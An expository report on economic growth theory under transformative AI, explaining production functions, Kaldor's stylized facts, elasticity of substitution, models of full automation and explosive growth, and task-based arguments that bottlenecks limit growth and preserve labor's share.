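# Economic growth under transformative AI and the future of labor's share of income

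## How economists model growth, wages and labor's share

The economics of transformative AI is the part of growth theory that studies what happens to output, wages and the division of income when machines can do most or all of the work people now do. Transformative AI means AI that substitutes for labor closely enough to end one or both of two long-standing patterns in industrial economies: a steady growth rate and a steady share of income going to workers. Many writers instead use the term artificial general intelligence (AGI), but they agree less on what it means. Some mean machines that can do all cognitive work, while others include physical work as well.

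In 1960 Herbert Simon, an economist and a founder of AI research, predicted that machines would soon replace all human labor. They did not, and for decades few economists modeled what would happen if they did. Trammell and Korinek (2020), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, surveyed the existing models and found that their results vary widely. Depending on the model, growth might fall, rise to a new steady rate, or accelerate without limit, and wages might fall toward zero or rise faster than ever. Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about the production function.

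### Output, inputs and pay

A production function gives the output an economy can get from its inputs. The simplest version is Y = F(K, L). Y is output, everything the economy produces in a year, treated as a single good. L is labor. K is capital, meaning inputs that people or machines have produced, such as machinery, buildings, chips and robots. An economy can add to its capital, but not its labor, by saving part of its output and investing it, and this difference matters throughout the rest of the report.

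Economists usually assume constant returns to scale, which means that doubling both inputs doubles output. Trammell and Korinek justify this by arguing that a second Earth with the same people and machines would presumably produce as much as the first. Increasing only one input has diminishing returns, so a tenth machine for the same worker adds less output than the second did.

The marginal product of an input is the extra output from one more unit of it, with the other inputs held fixed. In a competitive market, a firm that pays workers less than they add to output will lose them to a rival that offers a little more, and a firm that pays them more than they add loses money on each one. So the wage, w, equals the marginal product of labor. By the same reasoning, the rental price of capital, r, equals the marginal product of capital. Under constant returns to scale, the payments to labor,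 wL, and to capital, rK, add up to output, Y. The labor share is wL/Y, and the capital share is the rest.

Take an economy with one unit of capital, one unit of labor and an output of 1, in which one percent more labor would raise output by 0.6 percent. The marginal product of labor is 0.6, so the wage is 0.6 and the labor share is 60 percent. Owners of capital receive the other 0.4. Rearranging the definition of the labor share gives an identity worth keeping in mind:

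wage = labor share × output per worker

These results assume competitive markets and full employment. In practice, people would stop working well before their wage reached zero, and Trammell and Korinek suggest interpreting a collapsing wage in these models as widespread unemployment.

### Kaldor's two regularities

In 1957 the Cambridge economist Nicholas Kaldor wrote of "remarkable historical constancies" in the growth of capitalist economies, and in 1961 he listed six "stylized facts" that a theory of growth should explain (reprinted in Smith 2019, *The Great Ratios in economics*). Two of them, steady productivity growth and a roughly constant labor share of income, have become the benchmark for judging whether AI is transformative. Kaldor pointed out that together they imply wages rise in proportion to productivity. The list also includes a steady ratio of capital to output and a steady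 rate of profit.

The United States is the usual example of the first regularity, steady growth in output per person. *The Facts of Economic Growth* (Jones 2015) shows US output per person rising from about $3,000 in 1870 to more than $50,000 in 2014, in 2009 dollars. That is around 2 percent a year, which doubles income every 35 years. Output per person fell by nearly 20 percent in four years during the Great Depression, but by 1939 the economy had passed its earlier peak. The growth rate has been roughly steady, averaging 1.76 percent a year from 1870 to 1929 and 2.23 percent from 1929 to 2007. The second regularity is a stable labor share, which in the United States averaged 65.8 percent between 1948 and 2000 but has been lower since.

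Robert Solow, who built the standard growth model, questioned whether Kaldor's stylized facts were facts at all. In 1961 Lawrence Klein and Richard Kosobud fitted trends to American data for 1900–1953 and found that most of the supposedly constant ratios drifted, although labor's share was one of two that did not. Smith plots the British wage share back to 1760 and lets readers judge whether it is stable. Most growth theorists have not shared these doubts, and by the time Jones and Romer published *The New Kaldor Facts* (2010), the original list was textbook material.

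The longer historical record gives more reason for caution about the growth rate, because two percent a year is a feature of the industrial era and growth has sped up greatly at least once before. By the estimates Jones uses, living standards in the West only about doubled between the year 1 and 1820, from roughly $600 to $1,200 per person in 1990 dollars. Growth then averaged 1.24 percent a year until 1900 and 1.94 percent over the following century.

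Kaldor thought conventional theory could not explain his list of facts about growth. Capital per worker had risen for generations without lowering the return on capital, which should have fallen if each extra machine added less to output than the last.

### When capital becomes plentiful

In these models, growth, wages and labor's share depend on how easily capital can replace labor. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, ε. If wages rise by 1 percent relative to the rental price of capital, firms use ε percent more capital per worker. Equivalently, 1 percent more capital per worker lowers the rental price of capital relative to the wage by 1/ε percent.

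The effect of more capital on its share of income therefore depends on whether ε is above or below one. When ε is below one, the return on capital falls proportionally more than the quantity of capital rises, so capital owners receive a smaller share of income. Economists then call the inputs gross complements. Left and right shoes are the extreme case, with an elasticity of zero, because extra left shoes are useless without right ones. Food and other goods are a milder case, since people spent a larger share of their income on food when it was scarce. When ε is above one, the inputs are gross substitutes, and the input that becomes more plentiful takes a larger share. Factory-made goods gained share from handmade goods in this way after the Industrial Revolution. When ε is exactly one, the changes in price and quantity offset each other and the shares stay constant.

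The usual way to build this into a model is the constant-elasticity (CES) production function, in which ε is the same however much of each input there is. A version that fits the small economy above is

Y = (0.4K^ρ + 0.6L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (ε − 1)/ε.

The parameter ρ expresses ε in a form that simplifies the algebra. It is negative for gross complements and positive for gross substitutes. When the two inputs are perfect substitutes, ρ equals 1 and the function becomes a weighted sum, Y = 0.4K + 0.6L. The formula is undefined at ρ = 0, but it approaches the Cobb–Douglas function, Y = K^0.4 × L^0.6, as ρ approaches zero. Differentiating Y with respect to L gives the wage, 0.6(Y/L)^(1−ρ), and multiplying the wage by L/Y gives the labor share, 0.6(L/Y)^ρ.

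With K = L = 1, output is 1 and both the wage and the labor share are 0.6, whatever the value of ε. Now raise capital to 10 and leave labor at 1. For ε = 0.5, ρ is −1 and output is 1/(0.4/10 + 0.6) = 1/0.64, or 1.56. The other cases go the same way:

| ε | Output | Labor share | Wage | Return on each unit of capital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before the change, any ε | 1 | 60% | 0.60 | 0.40 |
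| 0.5 | 1.56 | 94% | 1.46 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 2.51 | 60% | 1.51 | 0.10 |
| 2 | 3.48 | 32% | 1.12 | 0.24 |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 4.60 | 13% | 0.60 | 0.40 |

In the first of these economies, ten times the machinery yields only 56 percent more output, because there are too few people to work with it. Capital owners' total income falls from 0.40 to just under 0.10, even though they own ten times as much capital, and workers receive nearly all of the output. Adding still more capital raises output very little, since output cannot exceed 1/0.6, or about 1.67, unless the amount of labor or its productivity increases.

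If capital and labor are instead perfect substitutes, each unit of capital in this example does two-thirds of what a worker does, however much capital there already is. Output more than quadruples while the wage stays the same, so labor's share of income falls to 13 percent.

A falling labor share does not by itself show whether workers are getting richer or poorer. In the row for ε = 2, labor's share falls from 60 to 32 percent, yet the wage nearly doubles. The wage is labor's share multiplied by output per worker, which rises to three and a half times its initial level. When capital increases further, to K = 100, workers receive 99 percent of income and a wage of 1.64 if ε = 0.5, compared with 13 percent of income and a wage of 2.76 if ε = 2.

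None of the four wages is below 0.6. A later edition of the survey, *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2023), shows more generally that adding capital cannot lower the wage in any economy with only these two inputs and constant returns. Models in which wages fall have to add something, such as a fixed supply of land.

### How growth and the labor share stayed steady

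Most estimates put ε for today's economies at or below one. If it is below one, the example seems to rule out Kaldor's regularities. Capital per worker has grown many times over, so output should have levelled off near its ceiling and labor's share should have risen towards 100 percent.

Economists add technology to the model by writing the production function as F(AK, BL). A is capital-augmenting technology, so a machine that does twice the work counts as two machines. The table therefore also gives the effect of making every machine ten times as productive, and when ε is below one, better machines raise output only up to the same ceiling as more machines do. B is labor-augmenting technology, which makes each worker count for more.

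If B rises tenfold along with K, effective labor and capital both equal 10, and constant returns mean that output is also 10. Because the ratio of effective labor to capital has not changed, labor still receives 60 percent of output and each unit of capital still earns 0.40. The wage rises tenfold to 6. These results hold for every value of ε, and they answer Kaldor's puzzle about profits, since the return on capital does not fall as long as effective labor grows as fast as capital.

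Saving keeps capital in line with effective labor. The less capital there is relative to effective labor, the more output each unit of capital produces, and the faster a given saving rate makes the capital stock grow. The ratio of capital to output settles at the saving rate divided by the growth rate of output. Suppose output grows by 3 percent a year (2 percent per person and 1 percent from population) and people save 9 percent of it after replacing worn-out capital. The ratio is then 3, about what Jones reports for the total US capital stock.

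Despite its name, labor-augmenting technology can lower wages. If B rises tenfold with ε = 0.5 and capital stays at 1, output rises to 2.17, but labor's share falls to 13 percent and the wage falls to 0.28, less than half its old level. The wage falls because labor has become abundant relative to the machines workers need. Workers benefit from this kind of technology only if investment then adds enough capital.

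In 1961 Hirofumi Uzawa proved that, in the standard model, steady growth with constant shares requires labor-augmenting technology. Jones and Scrimgeour (2004) state in *The Steady-State Growth Theorem* that if output per worker grows at a constant rate g, and the shares of labor and capital are constant and above zero, then one can write technology as purely labor-augmenting, with its level, B, growing at rate g.

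The intuition comes from the return on capital, which equals the capital share times output per unit of capital. Both are constant on a steady path, so the return is too. But the hours of labor behind each unit of output shrink at rate g, so the return stays constant only if the effective labor supplied by each hour grows at rate g. The Cobb–Douglas function is not really an exception, because when ε = 1 any improvement in capital can be rewritten as an improvement in labor.

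Economists in the 1960s tried to explain why technology would be so lopsided, but they reached no clear answer. Trammell and Korinek favor an argument that Daron Acemoglu published in 2003. He argued that capital accumulates and labor does not, so labor is the scarce input and inventors profit most by relieving that scarcity. If that is right, AI could end this pattern, because once machines can do people's work, labor would no longer limit output and inventors would profit most by making better machines.

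### Kinds of growth

Much of the dispute is about growth rates, and "faster growth" can mean several things. The mildest is a one-time gain. When capital rises tenfold with ε = 0.5, output rises from 1 to 1.56. The economy grows faster during the rise, and afterwards it is richer but grows no faster than before.

Exponential growth has a constant rate. For example, the size of an economy that doubles every period goes from 1 to 2, 4, 8 and then 16. Kaldor's first regularity describes this kind of growth, with a doubling time of 35 years. AI could permanently raise the rate, say from 2 to 10 percent, and growth would still be exponential.

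In double-exponential growth, the growth rate itself grows exponentially. For example, output might start at 1, double to 2 in the first period, quadruple to 8 in the second, rise 16-fold to 128 in the third and 256-fold to 32,768 in the fourth. This can happen when machines build machines and each year's designs improve on the last by a fixed percentage. Output grows very fast but remains finite at every date.

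Under hyperbolic growth, the growth rate rises with the level already reached, so each doubling takes less time than the last. Trammell and Korinek give the example of a technology whose growth rate is proportional to its own level. If the first doubling takes one period, the second takes half a period, the third a quarter, and so on. These times add up to two periods, at which point output in the model becomes infinite. If the first doubling took 35 years, that would happen in year 70.

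"Explosive growth" covers the last two kinds, in which the growth rate keeps rising. No real economy could follow either forever, and Trammell and Korinek observe that physics rules out even endless exponential growth. They read the curves as describing a limited period, which ends when land, energy or something else runs short. How long that period lasts and how high output gets before it ends are empirical questions.

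### Where the models part

Trammell and Korinek conclude that once machines can replace people throughout production, growth speeds up dramatically and labor's share falls toward zero, while wages could rise or fall. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, argue that explosive growth is restrained by "weak links", tasks that hold back total output however well machines do the rest. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, thinks an acceleration distinctly possible but expects weak links to slow it. A third position is that labor's share vanishes but people still work for pay. The disagreement is largely about how far machines can replace people in all tasks, rather than most, and whether automating research would be enough to make growth explode while other work still needs people. Wages also depend on whether resources such as land become scarce, and whether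 new technology keeps making workers more productive or improves only the machines. Another question is how much political power people keep when no ruler or owner would lose much if they stopped working.

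## The case that full automation makes growth explode and labor's share vanish

Before the Industrial Revolution, land limited output, and population adjusted to the food supply. Since then, labor has been the limiting input. Korinek, in slides published by the Bank of England, expects AI to start a third period in which both capital and labor are reproducible. If machines can do every job, including building more machines, their owners can expand the workforce as fast as they are willing to invest.

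The argument requires machines that do all work, physical as well as cognitive. Trammell and Korinek define AGI as matching skilled people only at cognitive tasks, so it would have to lead to robots that can mine, build and repair. In the abstract of their survey, published in the *Annual Review of Economics* in 2026, they call their conclusion about growth and labor's share robust, even if machines take over production but not research.

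### Capital that builds capital

Suppose machines and people are perfect substitutes, so that

Y = AK + BL.

People produce BL, and machines produce AK without human help. Because people can either consume output or turn it into new capital, A is also the number of machines one machine can build in a year.

Let owners invest a share s of capital's income, and let a fraction d of the capital stock wear out each year. Investment adds sAK and wear removes dK, so the stock grows at the rate sA − d, which doesn't depend on its size. In an ordinary economy, each extra machine has fewer workers to run it and adds less than the one before, so growth from investment alone fades. Under full automation, machines also do the workers' jobs, so growth continues even if technology never improves.

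How fast growth continues depends on A. With saving of 20 percent and depreciation of 5 percent, capital grows by 1.7 percent a year if A is 1/3 and by 15 percent if A is 1. If A is below 1/4, machines wear out faster than the savings from their income can replace them, and growth eventually stops. So an economy could automate everything and still grow slowly if its machines were expensive enough relative to what they produce.

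The labor share is BL/(AK + BL), which falls toward zero as capital accumulates. Take an economy where it starts at 60 percent, and let AK grow by 15 percent a year while BL stays fixed:

| Year | Machines' output (AK) | People's output (BL) | Total output | Labor share | Growth of total output |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 60% | 6.0% |
| 10 | 1.62 | 0.60 | 2.22 | 27% | 10.9% |
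| 20 | 6.55 | 0.60 | 7.15 | 8% | 13.7% |
| 30 | 26.5 | 0.60 | 27.1 | 2% | 14.7% |

Workers lose nothing in absolute terms in this example, though in other versions of the model wages rise or collapse. If workers saved part of their wages, growth would be faster in the early years.

With A fixed, growth rises but levels off at 15 percent. If A rises too, growth becomes explosive, or more precisely double-exponential. If machines improve by 2 percent a year, A doubles about every 35 years, and the growth rate of capital rises from 15 percent to 35 percent after one doubling and 75 percent after two. Trammell and Korinek expect A to rise faster than machine productivity does today, as inventors turn from improving workers to improving machines.

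Capital can drive growth by itself without being a perfect substitute for labor, but it must be a gross substitute (ε above one) and productive enough to outpace its own wear. In the CES economy with equal starting stocks and ε = 2, output per unit of capital falls as capital accumulates, but never below 0.4², or 0.16. When ε is one or less, it falls to zero. At the saving and depreciation rates above, 0.16 is still too low to sustain growth, because investment would add 3.2 percent to the capital stock each year while 5 percent wore out. The machines would have to be about 1.6 times as productive.

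### How productive the machines would be

Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, concludes from standard data on US industry that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year (*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, 2026). Binder uses input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others, to work out how fast the whole system could reproduce itself if labor were free. Binder discusses this method in the Forethought podcast episode *How fast is post-AGI growth*. The forum essay *The industrial explosion* gives a similar figure, with robots and factories built from current physical technology copying themselves about once a year.

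In the simple model, output doubles every year if sA − d = 1. With 5 percent depreciation, output per unit of capital (A) would have to be 5.25 if people invested 20 percent of output, or 1.75 if they invested 60 percent. Today's economy, which also uses human labor, produces about a third of a unit of output per unit of capital.

In *Catch-up growth after AI*, Latham-Proença (2026) acknowledges having no credible estimate of A for a capital stock made up of robots, data centers, power systems, mines and everything needed to reproduce them. The note instead uses a growth rate of 18 percent a year from simulations by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, who assumed A = 0.5. At that rate, output doubles about every four years. Input-output tables describe existing industries, so an estimate that treats labor as free also assumes that robots are cheap relative to the equipment they operate. There are no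 data on that yet from any economy.

### Hanson's model

The modern version of the argument goes back to the economist Robin Hanson's 2001 paper *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, which modified a standard growth model so that labor could be either human or artificial. In the model, ordinary computers make people more productive, while intelligent machines replace them, and the cost of both halves every two years. At first nobody builds intelligent machines, because they would cost more than they could earn. Once they pay for themselves, investors build as many as the economy can profitably employ.

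In Hanson's main example, output grows by 4.3 percent a year before that point, doubling every 16 years, and by 45 percent a year afterwards, doubling every 18 months. If consumers insist on people for some jobs, such as personal service, and those jobs still make up 5 percent of output, the doubling time afterwards is 27 months.

Most of this acceleration comes from the assumption about computer prices. If those prices stay constant in Hanson's growth formula and everything else is unchanged, growth rises only from 2.9 to 4.3 percent. The tenfold jump requires the cost of an artificial worker, including any body it needs for physical work, to keep halving every two years. That is a much stronger assumption than assuming such a worker can be built.

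Hanson was cautious in other respects. Doubling every input in the model less than doubles output, and in the main example technology improves no faster when the economy grows faster. When Hanson instead let technology improve with production experience, cutting the share of human-only work from 25 to 24 percent made growth accelerate without limit. Because the results are so sensitive to the assumptions, the 18-month figure is better read as an illustration than a forecast.

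The transition can also begin before machines can do every job. In a second version of the model, people's advantage over computers varies by job, and computers first take the jobs where it is smallest. In Hanson's example, computers go from doing a quarter of job types to three quarters in four years. The example assumes that people's relative advantage is three times as large at the three-quarters point as at the one-quarter point, and that output per person grows by 22 percent a year over that period.

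Hanson also cited an extrapolation of past world growth that gave a median date of around 2025 for the world economy to start doubling every one to two years, which has not happened.

### Why automation might not need cheaper robots

Falling machine costs are one route to full automation, but Trammell and Korinek describe another that depends on rising wages. In their model firms can use capital either as equipment, which helps workers, or as robots, which replace them:

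Y = A(zK)^α × (L + θ(1 − z)K)^(1−α).

A is now the productivity of the whole economy. Equipment makes up a fraction z of capital, and robots make up the rest. One unit of capital in robot form does the work of θ people, so replacing one person takes 1/θ units of capital.

While there are no robots, a unit of equipment adds αY/K to output and a worker adds (1 − α)Y/L. A unit of capital in robot form would add θ times as much as a worker. Firms start building robots when that exceeds what the same capital would earn as equipment, which happens once

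K/L > (1/θ) × α/(1 − α).

Capital per worker rises as the economy grows, so it eventually passes any fixed threshold.

Suppose α is 1/3, the economy has $500,000 of capital per worker, and the capital stock equals three years' output. The wage is then about $110,000. A robot that can do any job costs $10 million, and the same money invested in equipment earns about $1.1 million a year, so nobody buys the robot. If wages and capital per worker both rise by 2 percent a year, the wage reaches $1.1 million after about 116 years, and robots become profitable even at the same price. If their price also falls by 10 percent a year, they become profitable after about 18 years.

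Past the threshold, output is once again a weighted sum of capital and labor. Trammell and Korinek infer that if it is possible, at some cost, to build machines that can do all work, rapid growth and a collapsing labor share will probably arrive eventually, even if not soon. They also doubt that policy could permanently keep technology favorable to labor, because doing so would become increasingly inefficient.

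The price of robots must also not rise along with wages, a condition their model satisfies by assumption. If making robots takes people, higher wages make robots more expensive too, and the threshold moves further away. Ray and Mookherjee (2021), in *Growth, automation, and the long-run share of labor*, make this condition precise and call it self-replication.

In their example, which has no technical progress, machinery and labor combine to make robots with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5. Either people or robots can supply the labor, and one robot does the work of ν people. Even with unlimited machinery, one person's labor can produce at most two robots' worth of services, so one robot can produce at most 2ν. If ν is above one half, robots can produce more robot services than they use up. The price of robot services then stays bounded however high wages go, and with patient enough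 savers the economy grows forever while labor's share falls to zero. If ν is one half or less, nobody makes robots, growth stops, and labor keeps half of income.

Estimates that put today's elasticity of substitution between capital and labor at or below one describe how firms respond while they still assign most tasks to people. In Ray and Mookherjee's model, an industry can have little scope to substitute machinery for labor and still replace the people who supply the labor. Similarly, in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), capital and labor may be complements at any given level of automation, but firms automate more tasks as data and capital accumulate, until capital dominates production. Today's elasticity is therefore weak evidence against eventual automation, though it is good evidence that the process has not gone far.

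### Would people keep saving enough?

The growth rate sA − d depends on both saving and machines, and automation changes who has the income to save. Trammell and Korinek cite work by Andrew Berg and colleagues in which people who live on wages save less than people who live on capital, so moving income to capital owners would raise saving. Other economists, including Jeffrey Sachs and Laurence Kotlikoff in 2012, studied economies where retirees own most of the capital and spend it. The young in these economies save out of their wages, so automation that lowers wages can leave the next generation with less capital.

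Trammell and Korinek reply with the Euler equation, the standard condition for how an investor spreads consumption over time. Someone who gives up a unit of consumption this year gets back 1 + A − d next year. The investor discounts next year's consumption at a rate δ for impatience. Extra consumption is also worth less to a richer person, and η measures how much less: its value falls by η percent when consumption rises by 1 percent. The investor saves up to the point where the return just makes up for both, which gives

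growth of consumption = (A − d − δ)/η.

Korinek and Suh's simulations, as Latham-Proença describes them, use A = 0.5, d = 0.10, δ = 0.04 and η = 2, which gives the growth rate of 18 percent a year mentioned earlier. Households finance that growth by investing 56 percent of output. They save more because the return on saving is so high.

For any fixed η, the right-hand side keeps rising as long as A does. Growth stays moderate only if η rises without limit as people get richer, meaning that they become so satiated that extra consumption is worth almost nothing to them. With the same d and δ, holding growth at 2 percent would require an η of nearly 500 once A reached 10.

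The equation describes an investor who, unlike retirees, plans for the indefinite future. But perhaps not everyone has to be this patient. In Ray and Mookherjee's model, one group of sufficiently patient households is enough, because their wealth keeps compounding while others spend theirs.

Financing the transition is a harder problem, because capital's income may not yet be large enough to pay for it. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, define "automation breakaway" as the point at which saving by the owners of capital and artificial labor can pay for further automation without any saving by workers. Before that point, automating too fast can be self-defeating because it shrinks the wages that help pay for it. The simplest counterpart in the AK model is the condition sA > d, although breakaway also requires enough saving to cover the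 cost of automating more tasks.

Edhan and Hellman find that automation can increase the saving that funds further automation, even when the latest step lowers output, if it shifts enough income to people who save more of it. They assume a fixed saving rate for each kind of income, so the model doesn't test how owners would actually behave. Their result does suggest that the loss of workers' saving mainly threatens the early stages of automation, and that the threat fades once most income comes from machines.

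A reader of *The AI industrial explosion*, a LessWrong post, raised a related objection, asking whether consumers could afford all this output. In these models total income equals total output, so somebody can always afford it. If workers earn little, the owners have the income, and growth continues as long as they want to invest it or spend it on something, such as monuments or weapons. If they wanted neither more goods nor more capital, there would be no reason to produce so much, which is again the case of rising η.

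### Land, energy and materials

Machines can copy themselves, but they cannot copy land or ore. Hanson's model leaves room for such limits through its diminishing returns, and Trammell and Korinek make them explicit by adding a fixed quantity of natural resources, N:

Y = A × F(K, L)^ᾱ × N^(1−ᾱ).

F combines capital and labor, which together receive a share ᾱ of output. Owners of natural resources receive the rest. A is again the productivity of the whole economy. After full automation F grows at practically the same rate as capital, and capital in turn grows in line with output. A 1 percent rise in capital adds only ᾱ percent to output, so in the long run

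g_Y = g_A + ᾱg_Y, which rearranges to g_Y = g_A/(1 − ᾱ).

Capital accumulation can no longer sustain growth by itself, because g_Y is zero if technology stands still, but it multiplies the effect of technical progress. The natural resource share is below 5 percent today. At 5 percent, ᾱ is 0.95 and each percentage point of technical progress yields 20 points of growth. Before automation, with a fixed workforce and a capital share of one third, it yields 1.5 points. *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (Aghion, Jones and Jones, 2019) includes an equation of the same form, from Joseph Zeira's 1998 model of automation. The fixed input in that model is labor, so automation raises the multiplier by shrinking labor's share.

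Growth approaches 20 percent, but it can do so very slowly. Suppose technical progress is 1 percent a year, saving is 20 percent, depreciation is 5 percent, and labor's contribution is small enough to ignore. If a unit of capital at first yields a third of a unit of output, growth starts at 2.6 percent a year and reaches only about 8 percent after 80 years. If a unit of capital at first yields one unit of output, growth starts at about 15 percent. The productivity of machines therefore matters much more than the resource share for the first few generations.

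The formula also assumes that producers can substitute capital for resources with an elasticity of exactly one, so the resource share never rises. If the elasticity is below one, capital and resources are gross complements, and scarce resources limit output. With an elasticity of 0.5 and an initial resource share of 5 percent, a tenfold rise in capital raises output about sevenfold, and resource owners collect 34 percent of it. A hundredfold rise in capital raises output about 17-fold and the resource share to 84 percent. Output can never exceed 20 times its starting level unless people find ways to get more out of the same resources. As output nears that limit, growth can be only as fast as those improvements.

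Trammell and Korinek do not expect this limit to constrain growth in the foreseeable future. The share of income going to natural resources is not rising noticeably, humanity uses less than one five-thousandth of the energy that reaches the Earth's surface as sunlight, and rare-earth metals occur at low concentrations throughout the crust. Binder also argues in the Forethought interview that scarce raw materials are not a hard barrier.

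A factor of 5,000 is only a little over twelve doublings. If energy use grew in step with output, growth of 15 percent a year would use up that margin in about 61 years, and annual doubling would do so in about twelve. Trammell and Korinek also note that estimates often put the elasticity of substitution between energy and other inputs well below one in the short run, though higher over longer periods. The resource share may have stayed low only because people kept learning to use resources more efficiently. Resource limits therefore give good reason to expect any acceleration in growth to end, but little reason to rule one out. Even a 20-fold ceiling would exceed the growth in US output per person between 1870 and 2014.

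### Fast growth with a constant labor share

All these calculations treat output, or at least the part people consume, as a single good. Measured GDP growth is an average of the growth rates of many goods, weighted by how much people spend on each. Trammell (2026), in *GDP and prosperity across technology paths*, gives the example of an economy that produces only food, 5 percent more each year, until someone invents the string quartet, the supply of which grows by 1 percent a year. As food becomes abundant, people shift their spending to music, and measured growth falls toward 1 percent, although they have just as much food as before and the music as well. With self-replicating robots, prosperity could explode without GDP doing so, or the reverse.

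Growth can also be fast without labor's share vanishing if the economy produces more than one good. Machines might build other machines without human help while people are still needed to make the things consumers buy. Mookherjee and Ray emphasize that self-replicating capital can still drive rapid growth under these conditions, and Trammell and Korinek work out a case in which labor's share stays constant.

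In that case capital makes more capital at the rate sA − d, where s is now the fraction of the capital stock employed in making new capital. The rest works with people to produce consumption goods:

C = ((1 − s)K)^α × L^(1−α).

Consumption grows α percent for every 1 percent that capital grows, so its growth rate is α(sA − d). With A = 1, s = 0.2, d = 0.05 and α = 0.4, capital grows by 15 percent a year and consumption by 6 percent. The elasticity of substitution between capital and labor in this sector is exactly one, so workers keep receiving 60 percent of what people spend on consumption. If A rises, growth accelerates but their share does not change. Trammell and Korinek compare this to recent decades, in which manufacturing used more and more capital while demand for labor in services held up.

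They set the case aside because it requires the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor to be exactly one. If the elasticity is even slightly higher, labor's share of income in the consumption sector falls toward zero as capital accumulates.

Ray and Mookherjee consider a more robust version, in which machines can make all capital goods and some consumption goods, while other consumption goods, such as live music or handmade pottery, always need a person. Income per person still grows without limit. If spending shares stabilize in the long run, labor's share of income cannot exceed the share of spending on goods that need people. Those goods keep getting more expensive relative to everything else, so if buyers respond by switching to machine-made ones, labor's share goes to zero too.

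If capital and labor are gross complements in everything people consume, machines can still multiply, but consumption eventually grows only as fast as workers themselves become more productive.

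## The case that tasks machines cannot do will hold growth back

The models of explosive growth depend on machines that can do everything. If machines can do most work but not all of it, the remaining tasks may be bottlenecks that limit total output. The best-known version of this idea is Michael Kremer's O-ring model of 1993. It is named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, and would have done so even if every other part had been perfect.

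### An economy made of tasks

Joseph Zeira's 1998 model of automation divides production into many tasks. People can do all of them, and machines can do a fraction b. The task elasticity, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another, and in Zeira's model it is exactly one. Leaving out a constant, output is then

Y = K^b × L^(1−b).

This is the Cobb–Douglas function with a capital share of b. Each newly automated task therefore permanently shifts income from workers to capital owners, and growth speeds up as b rises. Industrial economies have been automating tasks for well over a century, but as *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* points out, neither result fits Kaldor's regularities.

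Aghion, Jones and Jones changed one assumption. They set σ below one, which makes the tasks gross complements. In a simple version, one unit of capital does one unit of any automated task, and one worker does one unit of any other task. Firms spread capital evenly over the automated tasks, so each task gets K/b, and each remaining task gets L/(1 − b) workers. Output is

Y = (b(K/b)^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − b)(L/(1 − b))^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1)).

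Here b appears twice in each term, once for the number of tasks an input covers and once for how thinly it is spread. Collecting the b's turns the expression into the familiar CES form F(AK, BL), with

A = (1/b)^(1/(1−σ)) and B = (1/(1 − b))^(1/(1−σ)).

When b rises, B rises and A falls. Automation therefore acts like labor-augmenting technology, even though nobody has become better at any task. The same people concentrate on fewer tasks and get more of each one done, while the same machines are spread over more tasks and do less of each.

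With σ = 0.5 the formula simplifies to Y = 1/(b²/K + (1 − b)²/L). Take an economy with one unit of labor, 1.5 units of capital and half of its tasks automated:

| | Tasks automated | Capital | Output | Labor share | Wage |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Start | 50% | 1.5 | 2.40 | 60% | 1.44 |
| More capital only | 50% | 15 | 3.75 | 94% | 3.52 |
| More automation only | 75% | 1.5 | 2.29 | 14% | 0.33 |
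| Both | 75% | 15 | 10.00 | 63% | 6.25 |

Increasing capital tenfold without further automation brings output close to its ceiling of 4, because half of the tasks still share a single unit of labor. Automating half of those tasks raises the ceiling to 16. Together, the two changes raise output more than fourfold and leave labor's share about the same. Automating that many tasks without more capital would reduce output, and firms would stop at 60 percent of tasks, where a machine costs as much as the worker it replaces.

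This could explain Kaldor's regularities. Suppose firms automate a constant fraction x of the remaining human tasks every year. B then grows at the rate x/(1 − σ), while A falls ever more slowly toward 1. If σ is 0.5 and firms automate 1 percent of the remaining tasks a year, B grows by 2 percent a year. Saving lets capital grow as fast as output, so growth and the shares of income going to capital and labor stay steady while automation continues.

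The pattern breaks if b reaches 1, because no human task is left to limit output and the economy becomes the AK economy of full automation. It also breaks if b stops rising before it reaches 1, because adding machines then only raises output toward a fixed ceiling.

### The Baumol effect and the price of computing

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol noticed that activities whose productivity grows slowly take a rising share of spending as everything else gets cheaper. A string quartet still needs four musicians, but their pay has to keep up with wages in industries where productivity has grown much faster. In the "more capital only" row of the example above, capital per automated task rises tenfold, but capital's share of income falls from 40 to 6 percent because the machines' work becomes so cheap.

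Computers are the clearest case in the data. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, according to Jones and Tonetti. In the US private business sector, the share of income that goes to owners of computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent during the boom of the late 1990s, and has since fallen to about 3 percent. Computers took over many new tasks in those years, which should have raised their share, so the fall in their price must have lowered it by more. But the data come from a December 2024 release and miss most of the recent spending on AI data centers.

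People with 100 million times the computing power of the 1970s are not 100 million times as productive. Jones argues in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that this is because a computer can invert a matrix very quickly, but a person still has to decide which matrix to invert.

Better and more plentiful machines lower capital's overall share of income, while automating more tasks raises it. In the task model, a stable share means that these two effects have roughly offset each other, but they need not continue to do so.

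### How much past growth came from automation

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future AI*, used a richer version of this model to measure how much automation contributed to US growth. Their numbers have changed between drafts, the latest of which came out in November 2026. In the March 2026 draft, which they marked as preliminary, people and machines improve at different rates on different tasks, and σ is 0.3. They chose a low value because most estimates of the capital–labor elasticity, ε, are below one, and σ should be lower than ε. This is because when wages rise, firms can automate more tasks as well as adjust how much of each task they use.

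Jones and Tonetti try to explain growth in total factor productivity, the part of output growth that more capital and labor do not account for. Their data cover the US private business sector from 1950 to 2023, agriculture from 1950 to 2021, and four industries from 1987 to 2017. In private business, total factor productivity grew by 1.2 percent a year.

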